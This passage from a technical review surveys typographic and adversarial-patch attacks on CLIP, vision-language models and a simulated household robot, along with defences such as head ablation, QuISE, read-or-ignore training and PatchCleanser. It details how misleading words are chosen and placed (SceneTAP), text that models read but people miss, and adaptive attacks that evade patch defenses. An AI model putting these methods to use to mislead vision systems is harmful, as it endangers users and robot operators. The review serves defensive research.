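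An experiment in the same study also casts doubt on the encoder explanation. The researchers trained a version of LLaVA 1.5 with an encoder that by itself scored 74.8 percent on the handwritten notes, compared with 33.9 percent for the original encoder. The new LLaVA was no more resistant than the original. Handwriting reduced its accuracy from 89.7 to 45.5 percent, a loss of 44 points, while the original fell from 97.2 to 54.7 percent, a loss of 42 points. The researchers did little to adapt the training to the new encoder, which may explain the new model's lower accuracy on clean images. Still, developers evidently can't assume that a resistant encoder will make the whole system resistant.

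### What makes text effective

In the SCAM photographs, average accuracy fell steadily as the note took up more of the image. The text's appearance also matters, though apparently less than its meaning. Lu and colleagues tested two vision-language models on 600 images with misleading text. The models averaged 57.1 percent accuracy with the text and 88.9 percent without it. Blurring the text, lowering its contrast, changing its font, rotating it or shrinking it raised accuracy to only 64.6 percent on average. Changing or removing its meaning, for instance by replacing "pen" with "object" or with nonsense characters, raised average accuracy to 86.6 percent. These averages combine all the changes of each kind, so they don't show the effect of contrast alone.

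In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) studied which words work as attacks and where to put them. They first placed different words in the centre of 100 images and asked LLaVA 1.5 a question about each. For the question "What is on this left wrist?", "Jessica" is irrelevant, "tattoo" is a possible answer but doesn't fit the picture, and "bracelet" fits both the question and the picture. Attacks succeeded most often with words that fit both and least often with words that fit neither.

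Lu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for words relevant to the question. In their test, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher when such words also fitted the picture. The two groups probably mean different things by fitting the picture. Lu and colleagues include text that the picture supports, which may point towards the correct answer, whereas Cao and colleagues looked for wrong answers that are plausible in the scene.

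To test placement, Cao and colleagues moved a word across two images in steps of 10 pixels and measured how much it raised the score of the wrong answer compared with the correct one. When the question was about the colour of a towel, the word "gray" had the strongest effect near the towel. In the other image, the effect was strongest near the snake that the question was about. Two images are too few to establish a general rule, but positions near the subject of the question also worked better in the later tests.

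SceneTAP, the full method, uses GPT-4o to choose a misleading word and a surface to put it on, such as a wall or a sign. An image generator then paints the word into the scene. The table gives average rates of wrong answers for four vision-language models, including GPT-4o.

| Type of question | No added text | Text in the centre | SceneTAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 12.4% | 29.1% | 44.3% |
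| Open answer | 47.2% | 47.9% | 62.1% |

The paper calls all of these error rates attack success rates, but the models often gave wrong answers without any added text. SceneTAP raised the error rate by about 32 percentage points on two-choice questions and 15 on open ones. When LLaVA had to recognise an object, plain text in the centre of the image caused more errors than SceneTAP, on 43.8 percent of images compared with 39.4 percent. Text in the centre can also cover part of the object, which may explain some of its effect.

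A separate test on LLaVA compared the steps of the method. Placing the word near the relevant part of the scene caused more errors than placing it in the centre. Moving it to a more natural surface reduced the errors slightly, and painting it into the scene increased them again. The image generator may also have altered other details, so a better fit with the scene may not explain the last increase.

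A natural appearance could also make people less likely to notice the attack. Cao and colleagues had ChatGPT rate how natural the text looked from 0 to 10. SceneTAP's text averaged between 4.7 and 6.1 across the sets of questions, while text in the centre averaged between 0.8 and 3.3. These scores don't establish that people would overlook SceneTAP's text. The researchers also misled several models by printing their words and putting them up in four real scenes, but four scenes are too few to estimate a success rate.

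### Two texts in the same place

A person and a model may read different text in the same image. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images, each with one text laid over another. Thin, sharp outlines form one text and soft shading forms the other. In one image, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

Ten people and six commercial models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, transcribed the images at two sizes. The table gives the share of texts they transcribed exactly.

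| Reader | Outlines, 512 × 512 pixels | Shading, 512 × 512 | Outlines, 64 × 64 | Shading, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models, asked for all text | 80.3–98.7% | 0% | 0% | 93.7–100% |
| Models, told about both layers | 94.0–99.7% | 0–1.0% | 0% | 95.0–100% |

At the larger size, people could read both texts, but the models almost always read only the outlined one. Telling the models about the second text and how to find it hardly helped. Some then gave a second answer more often, but it was usually unrelated to the shaded text. Shrinking the image removed the thin outlines, and the models could then read the shaded text almost perfectly.

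The models can therefore recognise the shaded letters, and the sharp outlines probably interfere with them in the larger image. İncidelen and colleagues didn't test either text on its own, so they can't rule out that soft letters are hard for the models to read at that size even without the outlines. The results also come from a single font.

The study measured how models read text, not whether the text changed their answers about a picture, so it doesn't establish whether these models are easier to mislead than those in SCAM. But it does show that resizing an image, which many systems do automatically, can change which words a model reads. This makes it harder to check images for text attacks, because a person who inspects the original may see both texts without knowing which one the model will read.

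### A household robot and a sticker

A wrong label can cause more trouble when a robot acts on it. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested this in a simulated home, where a robot had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. They put a sticker with the requested object's name on it, such as "cup", on a surface along the robot's expected route, closer to its starting point than the real object was.

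The robot's software found objects in the camera image, and CLIP scored how well each one matched the request. The highest-scoring object became the target if its similarity was at least about 0.28. In trials without stickers, the correct objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker with the right word could score as high as the requested object. The robot stored the target's location in its map and later went there to pick up the target without rechecking what it was.

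The original robot completed only 10 of the 1,199 available tasks. Iranmanesh and Liu used those 10 and another 49 in which it had failed only at putting the object down. With the sticker present, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of these 59 tasks, or 67.8 percent. In 37 cases it took the sticker itself. In the other three it took a knife in front of the sticker, because the word was visible in the background of the image CLIP scored. The robot delivered the wrong item in seven of these 40 cases. In the other 33 it carried the item to the right place but failed to put it down.

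Iranmanesh and Liu added the CLIP stage themselves. The original robot used a different recognition system that they describe as not susceptible to text, so the result applies only to robots that use CLIP in this way. They also placed the stickers to be easy to see and to come into view first, which favoured the attack. The experiment had no control with a blank sticker or an unrelated word, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the word, though the knife cases and the high similarity scores suggest that the word was important.

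The experiment also shows that one mistake can persist, because the robot kept the wrong label in its map, whereas a classifier that misreads a sign in one image may get the next image right. The robot sometimes explored for several seconds after first seeing the sticker and then went back for it.

### When it is right to follow the text

Text is often the best evidence of what an image contains. Salt and sugar look much the same in a jar, but a label can show which is which. In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 images. Adding the correct name to every image raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37 to 100 percent, according to the Alignment Newsletter.

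In the same issue of the newsletter, Rohin Shah objected to describing the apple case as a simple mistake. CLIP's task is to match images with captions, and web images containing the word "iPod" often have captions about iPods. If the only options are "apple" and "iPod", CLIP cannot answer that the picture shows an apple with a label on it. Shah later accepted evidence that better captions considerably reduce such errors, which supports the view that CLIP's output retains information about the apple. The chihuahua example also fits this view, since several dog classes kept their relative probabilities.

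This is a good objection to the claim that CLIP can't tell an apple from an iPod, but the answer is still wrong for someone who wants to know what the object is. Ambiguous captions also can't explain all the results. Goh and colleagues measured their success rates with a classifier trained to name objects, and Westerhoff and colleagues asked vision-language models what the image depicted, so "taxi" would be a wrong answer for a picture of a clock beside a note.

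How much weight a label deserves depends on how clear the picture is and how reliable the label is. If the picture and the label provide independent evidence, the odds that an object is A and not B are:

odds after reading = odds from the picture × P(label | A) / P(label | B)

If 95 percent of salt jars and 1 percent of sugar jars are labeled "salt", and a picture fits both equally well, the label makes salt 95 times as likely as sugar. If a picture instead makes an apple a million times as likely as an iPod, an equally reliable "iPod" label still leaves the apple more than 10,000 times as likely. A label that someone is equally likely to put on either object provides no evidence about which one it is.

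Following the text is therefore an error when the question is about the object, the picture already identifies it clearly, and the label is weak evidence or might be there to mislead. The SCAM photographs meet these conditions. Most of the models almost always chose the right object when the note was blank, and the handwritten words were on a separate piece of paper beside the object. A robot handling a closed box, by contrast, may have no better evidence than the label. A sticker with the word "cup" should count for much less, because the robot can check whether the object it is about to pick up is shaped like a cup.

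## How models come to follow text in images, and how the effect is reduced

CLIP-type models follow the words in an image largely because those words usually agree with the caption in the models' web training data.

### Reading as a short route to the caption

CLIP compares a picture with a caption through two vectors, f from its image encoder and g from its text encoder, each a list of 512 numbers in one common version. The matching score is their cosine similarity:

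similarity = (f · g) / (‖f‖ ‖g‖)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each training step uses thousands of image-caption pairs. It multiplies the scores by a factor that ends up near 100, converts them into probabilities with a softmax, and adjusts both encoders to make each image's own caption more probable. The caption of a book cover is often just the book's title, so an encoder that can read the title can identify the right caption without representing anything else in the picture.

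Suppose the vectors had only three numbers, with (1, 0, 0) for the caption "an apple" and (0, 1, 0) for "an iPod". A photograph of an apple has the vector (26, 22, 94), so its similarities to the two captions are 0.26 and 0.22. Multiplying by 100 makes the gap 4, and the softmax gives "an apple" 98 percent. A paper label then raises the second number from 22 to 28. The similarities become 0.256 and 0.276, and "an iPod" gets 88 percent, although the number for the apple is still 26.

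Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-recognition program on the nearly 2 billion images in LAION-2B and found text in 54.6 percent of them. For about 61 percent of those images, or a third of the whole collection, the caption repeated at least one visible word exactly. (The paper's introduction puts the share above 90 percent, which doesn't fit its own counts.)

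For *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 image-caption pairs from LAION by hand. In 20.7 percent, text was the only part of the image that matched the caption, and in another 19.1 percent both the text and the rest of the picture matched it. Another 9.8 percent contained unrelated text, such as the name of a website. Text in an image therefore matched the caption about four times in five.

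When Lin and colleagues painted over the words in images that also appeared in the captions, the average similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.299. Painting over similar areas at random places lowered it only to 0.334. The repeated words therefore added about 0.035 to the similarity, enough at CLIP's scale to change the odds between two captions by a factor of about 30. LAION's creators had kept only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored above about 0.28, so their filter favoured images that contained words from their captions.

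Lin and colleagues tested whether such captions shape what a model learns by training small CLIP models on different sets of 3 million image-caption pairs. A ResNet-50 trained on random pairs reached 20.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was 19.3 percent when every training image contained text but no caption repeated any of it, and 1.2 percent when captions took at least 80 percent of their words from the image. The harm to object recognition therefore came from captions repeating the text, not from the presence of text. Models trained only on images with text were better than the others at matching pictures of words to the words themselves.

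### Locating text inside CLIP

If a word and an object change different parts of the image vector, as in the apple example, it should be possible to remove one and keep the other. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, did this with a matrix W that reduces the 512 numbers to 256:

f' = W f, g' = W g

One method transforms CLIP's output vectors with a learned matrix, W. It trains W on ImageNet photographs with random words written on them, so that adding a word would barely change a photograph's new vector. Accuracy rose from 49.4 to 77.2 percent on 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, but fell from 56.7 to 50.4 percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Because the method works on CLIP's final output, it can't be used to find where in the network the written word enters the representation.

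Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for that place in five OpenCLIP vision transformers. Besides the lists of numbers for the tiles, these models have a summary vector, which gathers information from the tiles through attention and becomes the image vector at the end. At every layer, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the summary vector, the object in the photograph and the word they had written on it. Accuracy for the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy for the word was low in the first half of the network, then rose steeply to more than 99 percent at the last layer.

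Each attention layer consists of several heads, which compute their attention weights separately. Hufe and colleagues scored every head on 10,000 photographs with text at the bottom centre:

T = mean over images of (attention to tiles with text / attention to all tiles)

Both quantities refer to attention from the summary vector. A few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. This ranking is weak evidence by itself, because a head that always attends mostly to the bottom of the picture would also score high, and a head can attend to text without affecting the answer.

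The researchers therefore switched heads off by setting what they add to the summary vector to zero. They worked down the ranking and left a head off if this raised accuracy on images with misleading words in random places, as long as accuracy on ordinary images stayed within one percentage point of the original. They ended up switching off between 8 and 29 heads per model, or 4.5 to 10.1 percent of each model's total.

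In a second test, the researchers left the selected heads on and changed only how much of the heads' attention went to the tiles. The attack grew stronger with more attention to the tiles and weaker with less. This suggests that the heads help carry the text into the summary vector, since changing their attention should have made little difference if they merely responded to text that reached the vector by another route.

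The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with and without misleading words. Hufe and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy, "Text blurred", in which a text detector finds the words and a filter blurs them.

| OpenCLIP model | Misleading text: unchanged | Heads off | Text blurred | Ordinary images: unchanged | Heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
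| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

Switching off heads raised accuracy most for ViT-G, by 22.06 points, and no model lost as much as 1 point on ordinary images. Accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on three other collections of sticky-note attacks, so the selected heads also matter for attacks other than the overlays used to choose them. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, misleading labels reduced accuracy on one melanoma test from 84.1 to 62.1 percent, and switching off heads restored it to 81.4 percent.

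Blurring the text worked better at every model size, so it is the better choice for someone who just wants correct answers from these models. But it requires running a text detector on every image, while the heads have to be found only once.

Hufe and colleagues consider an adaptive attack on Dyslexify infeasible because an attacker can't optimise text by following gradients. That claim seems too strong, because an attacker could try thousands of words, fonts and positions on a copy of the altered model and keep whatever still works.

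### A faster search for the same heads

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, replace the step-by-step search with a calculation. For each head, they draw random directions in the space of its output and compute how much attention to tile j contributes along each one:

contribution of tile j = A_j · (V_j − F)

Here A_j is the attention weight on the tile, V_j is how strongly the tile points in the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all tiles. A tile contributes positively if it receives attention and points in that direction more strongly than the average. The method selects heads whose positive contributions come unusually often from tiles with text. It needs 1,280 unlabelled images and less than a minute per model. Hufe and colleagues' search took one to seven hours on their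 full training set, although they report that a much smaller sample gives nearly the same heads.

Liu and colleagues' method averaged 75.5 percent accuracy over five models and four collections of attacked images, compared with 69.4 percent for Dyslexify using the same small amount of data. On the three collections that both papers used, it led by 6.8 points, or by 4.6 points when compared with Dyslexify's originally published results. Liu and colleagues' method lowered average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images by about half a point.

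Both studies of heads found that text reaches the summary vector through a small number of heads in the later layers, but Liu and colleagues searched only the last fifth of the layers in their main tests, which weakens the agreement. When they mapped the whole second half of two models, they found text heads spread fairly evenly in ViT-B, but with a gap between layers 22 and 26 in ViT-H.

Dyslexify locates the heads through which a word enters the summary vector, but the model may work out what the letters mean much earlier, in the tiles. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, compared pairs of words that share a meaning but look different with pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. They found that a word's form and meaning already compete in the early layers.

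### What is lost when a model can't read

Models need to read text to interpret road signs and documents. Switching off attention heads lowered accuracy on a test of recognising cropped pictures of words, from 55.5 to 25.0 percent for ViT-B and from 74.8 to 54.5 percent for ViT-bigG. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend their models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

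Changing the training data involves a similar trade-off. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, another model that learns from images and captions, on 3 million pairs with different amounts of visible text, then trained it further to answer questions. The table gives BLIP's accuracy.

| Training pairs | Questions about the picture | Questions that require reading |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.1% | 15.4% |
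| Only images without text | 71.2% | 13.7% |
| Only images with text | 68.9% | 19.1% |

Removing all images with text also discards useful pictures, such as a wine bottle with a readable label. Maini and colleagues' filter instead covers the text, recalculates the similarity between each image and its caption, and drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. The model then trains on the remaining images with their text uncovered. With a starting pool of 64 million pairs, this raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3 to 32.5 percent. The filter is meant to improve object recognition, and the remaining images still contain plenty of text from which a model could learn to read.

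### Editing the words in the image

Changing the image is the only one of these approaches that works on a commercial model whose internals and training are out of reach. Blurring or deleting every word would also remove text that a question is about. QuISE, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, tries to avoid this by editing the text twice and comparing the answers:

1. A text detector and the vision-language model together find words that might affect the answer to the question.
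2. The model checks candidate replacements, mostly abstract words, and keeps two that have nothing to do with the question or the picture.
3. An editing program writes each replacement into its own copy of the image.
4. The model answers the question for both copies. If the two answers are valid and agree, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns the answer for the original image.

The word in the image is replaced with a different word in each of two copies. If the original word was misleading, the model should give the answer that the picture supports for both copies. If the question was about the word itself, the model's two answers should differ, and the original answer is kept.

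Across 8,558 attacked cases, QuISE raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, from 46.8 to 78.0 percent, and that of GPT-4.1-mini from 72.7 to 85.8 percent. On the four models tested, it corrected 67.9 to 75.0 percent of the errors the attacks caused and turned 0.5 to 1.1 percent of correct answers into wrong ones. More than half of the cases come from one benchmark on which Qwen2.5-VL began with 17.1 percent accuracy, so the overall gain depends heavily on it. On the real SCAM photographs of objects beside handwritten notes, Qwen2.5-VL improved from 89.7 to 98.6 percent.

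The low rate of new errors applies only to attacked images. On ordinary images with questions that require reading, Qwen2.5-VL kept 80.5 percent of its original score. With a single edit and no comparison, it kept 40.5 percent, about the same as with simple deletion. The comparison of two answers, rather than the choice of irrelevant words, must therefore preserve most of the reading ability. The remaining loss probably comes from questions where the model makes the same wrong guess from both copies.

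### When one question needs the text and another doesn't

Testing a model's resistance to misleading text and its reading ability on separate sets of images can't show whether it uses text selectively, because the sets may differ in many ways. RIO-Bench, introduced in *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025), therefore uses two kinds of question about the same scene. One is about which of four objects is present, and the other is about text in the picture. The model answers each question with and without misleading text added to the image.

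For the object question, the added text names one of the three wrong options. For the text question, a language model writes a plausible wrong answer, such as "Go" where the sign says "Stop", and the researchers place it some distance from the real text. In one example, the object is a computer monitor and the correct text is "iMac", and the misleading additions are "remote control" for the object question and "dell" for the text question. A model can fail both questions if it treats all writing as reliable, but it can't ignore all writing either, because the text question requires reading.

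Waseda and colleagues compared three remedies on 3,166 test scenes. The first is a prompt that has the model describe the picture's details before it answers. The second trains the model on questions about objects with misleading text, which teaches it to ignore writing. The third, read-or-ignore training, also uses 16,000 examples, but half of them are questions about text with misleading additions. The table gives accuracy for two of the six models.

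| Model and remedy | Object question, no attack | Object question, attacked | Text question, no attack | Text question, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unchanged | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| With the prompt | 86.1% | 71.4% | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Trained to ignore text | 97.6% | 98.1% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Read-or-ignore training | 97.4% | 97.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unchanged | 96.9% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
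| With the prompt | 96.6% | 76.1% | 71.4% | 68.4% |
| Trained to ignore text | 98.4% | 99.0% | 80.9% | 72.8% |
| Read-or-ignore training | 98.0% | 98.5% | 84.3% | 85.3% |

On object questions alone, training to ignore text was the best remedy for both models, but it lowered LLaVA's score by 19 points on text questions without an attack. Read-or-ignore training did about as well on object questions and preserved the models' ability to read text. On other collections of documents, charts and diagrams, Qwen averaged 84.7 percent after this training, compared with 85.1 percent before.

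Some of this success may come from a shortcut. In the object questions, the added word is always a wrong option, so a model can improve by ruling out whichever option is written on the image. Before the training, Qwen was least accurate (58.0 percent) when the added word was closest in meaning to the right answer. After the training, it was most accurate in those cases (99.2 percent).

Results on Typo-D, a benchmark of two-option questions, also suggest a shortcut. After read-or-ignore training, LLaVA's score on clean images fell from 94.9 to 86.3 percent, below the 91.7 percent it scored on attacked images. In RIO-Bench's text questions, the added text also has the same white letters with black outlines in training and testing, which could help a model recognise it by its appearance. A harder test would vary the lettering and sometimes add a correct word.

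Waseda and colleagues also repeated the training while changing only part of each model. When they changed only Qwen's language model, accuracy on attacked object questions rose from 65.9 to 98.5 percent, and reading performance stayed close to its original level. When they changed only the image encoder, that accuracy fell slightly, to 62.3 percent. This makes sense because the encoder processes the picture without the question, so it can't determine whether the text is relevant.

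The same limitation probably explains why switching off heads helps vision-language models so little. These models also use the vectors of all the tiles, so a word can reach the language model without passing through the summary vector. When Liu and colleagues applied their method to the image encoders of seven such models, accuracy on RIO-Bench's attacked object questions rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points, compared with typical gains of 15 to 25 points for CLIP alone. The published comparison leaves out RIO-Bench's text questions, where switching off these heads would be most likely to do harm.

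## Defences against adversarial patches

The standard way to make an image model robust is adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm alters images to fool the current model, which then trains on them with their correct labels. These alterations are usually faint and spread across the whole image, so the model doesn't learn to resist patches. The best face recognition network that Wu and colleagues trained with this method fell below 40 percent accuracy under the eyeglass attack, although the frames covered only 6.5 percent of the image. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was also below 70 percent, compared with 98.9 percent for a network without adversarial training.

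Randomized smoothing, another common defence, did worse. It classifies many noisy copies of an image (1,000 in this test) and returns the most frequent answer. Its accuracy fell below 20 percent under fairly weak eyeglass attacks and was often close to zero under strong ones.

Adversarial training made the network worse at recognising faces with small patches. With an optimised patch on 5 percent of the image, the ordinary network recognised 80.7 percent of the faces, while the eight adversarially trained versions recognised between 21.8 and 57.4 percent.

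### Training on worst-case rectangles

Wu and colleagues kept the training procedure and changed the attack. They looked for model parameters θ that minimise the loss under the most damaging rectangle:

min_θ E_{x,y} [ max_{l,d} L(f_θ(x'), y) ]

The inner maximisation, over the rectangle's location l and content d, is the rectangular occlusion attack. The algorithm runs this attack on each training image, typically with 30 or 50 optimisation steps, and trains the model on the attacked images. The rectangles covered about 10 percent of each face image and 5 percent of each traffic sign.

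The table gives accuracy under two of the three attacks tested. In the first, the attacker optimised several small stickers on a stop sign for 1,000 steps. In the second, an optimised patch covered part of a face image.

| Training or defence | Stop sign stickers | Patch on 10% of face image | Patch on 20% | Patch on 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Training on faint changes | 42.5% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
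| Randomized smoothing | 62.5% | 36.3% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| Training on worst-case rectangles | 90.5% | 97.8% | 81.2% | 24.2% |

Training on rectangles also gave much higher accuracy than the other two methods against the third attack, the eyeglass frames. Neither the frames nor the group of stickers is shaped like the training rectangle, so the model had learned something more general than ignoring rectangles.

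The training protects only against patches up to a certain size. The face model, trained on rectangles covering 10 percent of the image, held up well against patches covering 15 percent but failed at 25 percent. On traffic signs, the training lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.7 to 92.5 percent. A faster version, which searches only the positions with the largest gradients, had 95.8 percent accuracy on clean images but 84 percent under the sticker attack.

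These were small tasks, with ten faces and 16 kinds of sign, and the sticker attack used only 40 test images. Accuracy under the stickers barely changed between 10 and 1,000 attack steps, but a different attack could still do more damage.

### Finding the patch and covering it

Other defences leave the model unchanged and edit the image, finding the patch and covering it or painting over it before the model sees it. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2026) describes several such methods. PAD looks for regions that have little in common with their surroundings or that compress differently from the rest of the image. A segmentation model then sharpens the outline, and PAD paints the region black. APEX looks for signs such as blur and sharp boundaries, then inpaints the patch, filling the region with content that fits its surroundings.

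Removing a patch leaves an occlusion in its place. A cover exactly the size of the patch hides nothing more, because the patch already hid that part of the scene. A cover that is too large hides more of the scene, and a false detection hides part of a clean image. The fill can also mislead the model, as black squares do with an ordinary ResNet-50.

Inpainting a patch may avoid leaving an unnatural black square, but covering the patch can be safer for an object detector. *Adversarial Patch Robustness against Occlusion* (Bunzel and Gelbing, 2025) tested occlusions of various sizes and colours on APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches, and on ordinary photographs with a version of DPatch added. Covering a patch neutralised it once its position was known. It also took less computation than inpainting and reduced the false detections that often occur when a diffusion model invents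 the missing content.

The defence still has to find the patch. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained classifiers to tell images with a patch from clean ones, using ten patches from ImageNet-Patch. When the training and test images contained the same patch, a classifier using VGG16 features was at least 98 percent accurate in nearly every case. On patches not seen in training, vision transformer features worked better than VGG16 features. The second test is more relevant because an attacker can always make a new patch.

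Camera noise can make the patches more effective. Across these patches, ResNet-50 predicted the attacker's chosen class on 7.0 percent of images without noise and on up to 30.3 percent with noise. Random noise alone would rarely produce that class, so it must have strengthened the patches' effect.

### When the attacker knows the defence

A patch made for an undefended model may fail against a defence simply because its maker didn't expect one. An adaptive attacker includes the defence in the optimisation. If a detector gives each patch p a suspicion score D(p), for instance, the attacker can maximise:

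log Pr(target class) − λ · D(p)

λ sets how much attack strength the attacker gives up to avoid detection. If the defence blurs or repairs the image, the attacker can also include that step when optimising the patch.

One early defence removed image regions that strongly influenced the model's output, and another smoothed areas with abrupt changes in pixel values. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that both were ineffective against an attacker who knew the defence algorithm and the model.

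More recent defences have the same weakness. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 object detectors, using a dataset of 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. Adaptive attacks substantially bypassed the existing defences, though those that used complex or random models, or relied on properties common to all patches, were relatively robust. Randomness may only increase the computation an attack needs, however, because an attacker can average over the defence's random choices just as the patch objective averages over positions.

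Zheng and colleagues also found that the detector's average precision on the attacked object was a much better guide to how well a defence worked than accuracy in locating patches. Many researchers try to improve that accuracy, but it was a poor guide, probably because a defence can outline a patch perfectly and still leave the detector unable to recognise the person behind it. Patches that look like natural images were hard to defend against because they were unlike the patches in the training data, not because of their high-frequency detail, as researchers had commonly believed. Adding the new dataset to training improved existing defences' average precision by 15.09 percent.

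### PatchCleanser

Certified defences aim to prove robustness against every patch up to a stated size, even if the attacker fully knows the defence. PatchCleanser does this by covering each possible patch location in turn.

It first needs a set of masks in which at least one mask completely covers the patch, wherever it is. Take an image n pixels wide, a patch at most p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side. Xiang and colleagues compute the step s between positions and the mask's width m as follows, rounding s up to a whole number:

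s = (n − p + 1) / k

m = p + s − 1

For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image with six positions per side, s is 193 / 6, which rounds up to 33, and m is 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at the last pixel of the first mask, and one that starts at pixel 33 fits inside the second. The same holds vertically, so 6 × 6 = 36 square masks are enough for at least one to cover the whole patch wherever it is. Each mask covers about 8 percent of the image, four times the area of the patch.

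The defence then works in two rounds:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the 36 masked images. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add every mask in the set as a second mask, and classify the results. If all these answers agree with the first mask's answer, return it.
3. If no mask passes the second round, return the majority answer.

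If a patch makes a model label a dog "cat", the model will still answer "cat" under most masks, because they miss the patch, but it will answer "dog" under one that covers it. Since that mask hides the whole patch, the model should still answer "dog" wherever a second mask is added, and the defence returns "dog". If another mask covers only part of the patch and the model answers "fox", one of the second masks will cover the rest. The answer then changes to "dog", so the defence rejects "fox".

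The proof requires one condition: the model must classify the clean image correctly under every choice of two masks from the set. Both masks may be the same, so this includes single masks. If the condition holds, the defence cannot return a wrong answer for any patched version of the image:

- A wrong answer cannot be unanimous in the first round, because at least one mask removes the patch and gives the correct answer.
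- A wrong minority answer cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks removes the patch and gives the correct answer.
- A wrong majority answer cannot win by default. The mask that removes the patch would then be in the minority, and it would pass the second round.

With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 cases in which both masks are the same, so a tester has to check 666 masked versions of each clean image. The proof does not depend on the content of the patch, so the same guarantee covers a small label with a misleading word on it.

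Xiang and colleagues applied this test to ImageNet. With a vision transformer defended against a patch covering 2 percent of the image, they classified 83.9 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8 percent without the defence. They could certify 62.1 percent of the images, which means that no patch within the limits can push accuracy below that share. The remaining images may or may not be vulnerable.

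They also tested PatchCleanser with an actual attack on 1,000 images, using patches optimised against the undefended model. Accuracy was 77.2 percent with 100 steps at one random place, and 69.9 percent with 200 steps and ten places. PatchCleanser certified 63.6 percent of these images, and that guarantee holds however long the attacker keeps trying.

### Voting over vertical bands

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced an older method, De-randomized Smoothing, in 2020. It shows the model only a small part of the image at a time. In its best-known form, each view keeps one narrow vertical band and hides everything else. The model classifies the view from every band position, and the most common class becomes the final prediction.

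A patch can influence only the views in which it is visible. If the bands are b pixels wide and the patch p pixels wide, the patch appears in at most p + b − 1 of them. Each of these votes can move from the correct class to the runner-up, which changes the lead by two. The answer is therefore safe if:

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2 · (p + b − 1)

With bands 20 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch can change at most 51 votes. Each changed vote can cut the correct class's lead over the runner-up by two, so the patch can cut that lead by at most 102. If all 224 bands vote, including those that wrap around the edge of the image, a correct class that wins by 164 votes to 60 is safe because its lead is 104.

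The method doesn't need to search for the patch or assume anything about its height. But each view in this example shows less than 9 percent of the image, which is often too little to recognise an object. The table compares the method with PatchCleanser and two other early defences, PatchGuard and BagCert, whose networks compute each feature from only a small part of the image. All figures are those Xiang and colleagues report for ImageNet with a square patch covering 2 percent of the image.

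| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-randomized Smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | about 14 ms |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| PatchCleanser, ViT, 4 masks | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
| PatchCleanser, ViT, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy with 36 masks is higher than the clean accuracy of the three earlier methods. However, it is slow because it has to run the vision transformer at least 36 times, and a single undefended run takes about 17 milliseconds. Using four masks saves most of that time, but each mask must then be 128 pixels wide, which hides a third of the image.

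An attacker could also slow the system down by causing many disagreements in the first round, since each one requires another set of masked images. Xiang and colleagues offer a version of the second round that limits this work but slightly lowers accuracy on images without a patch.

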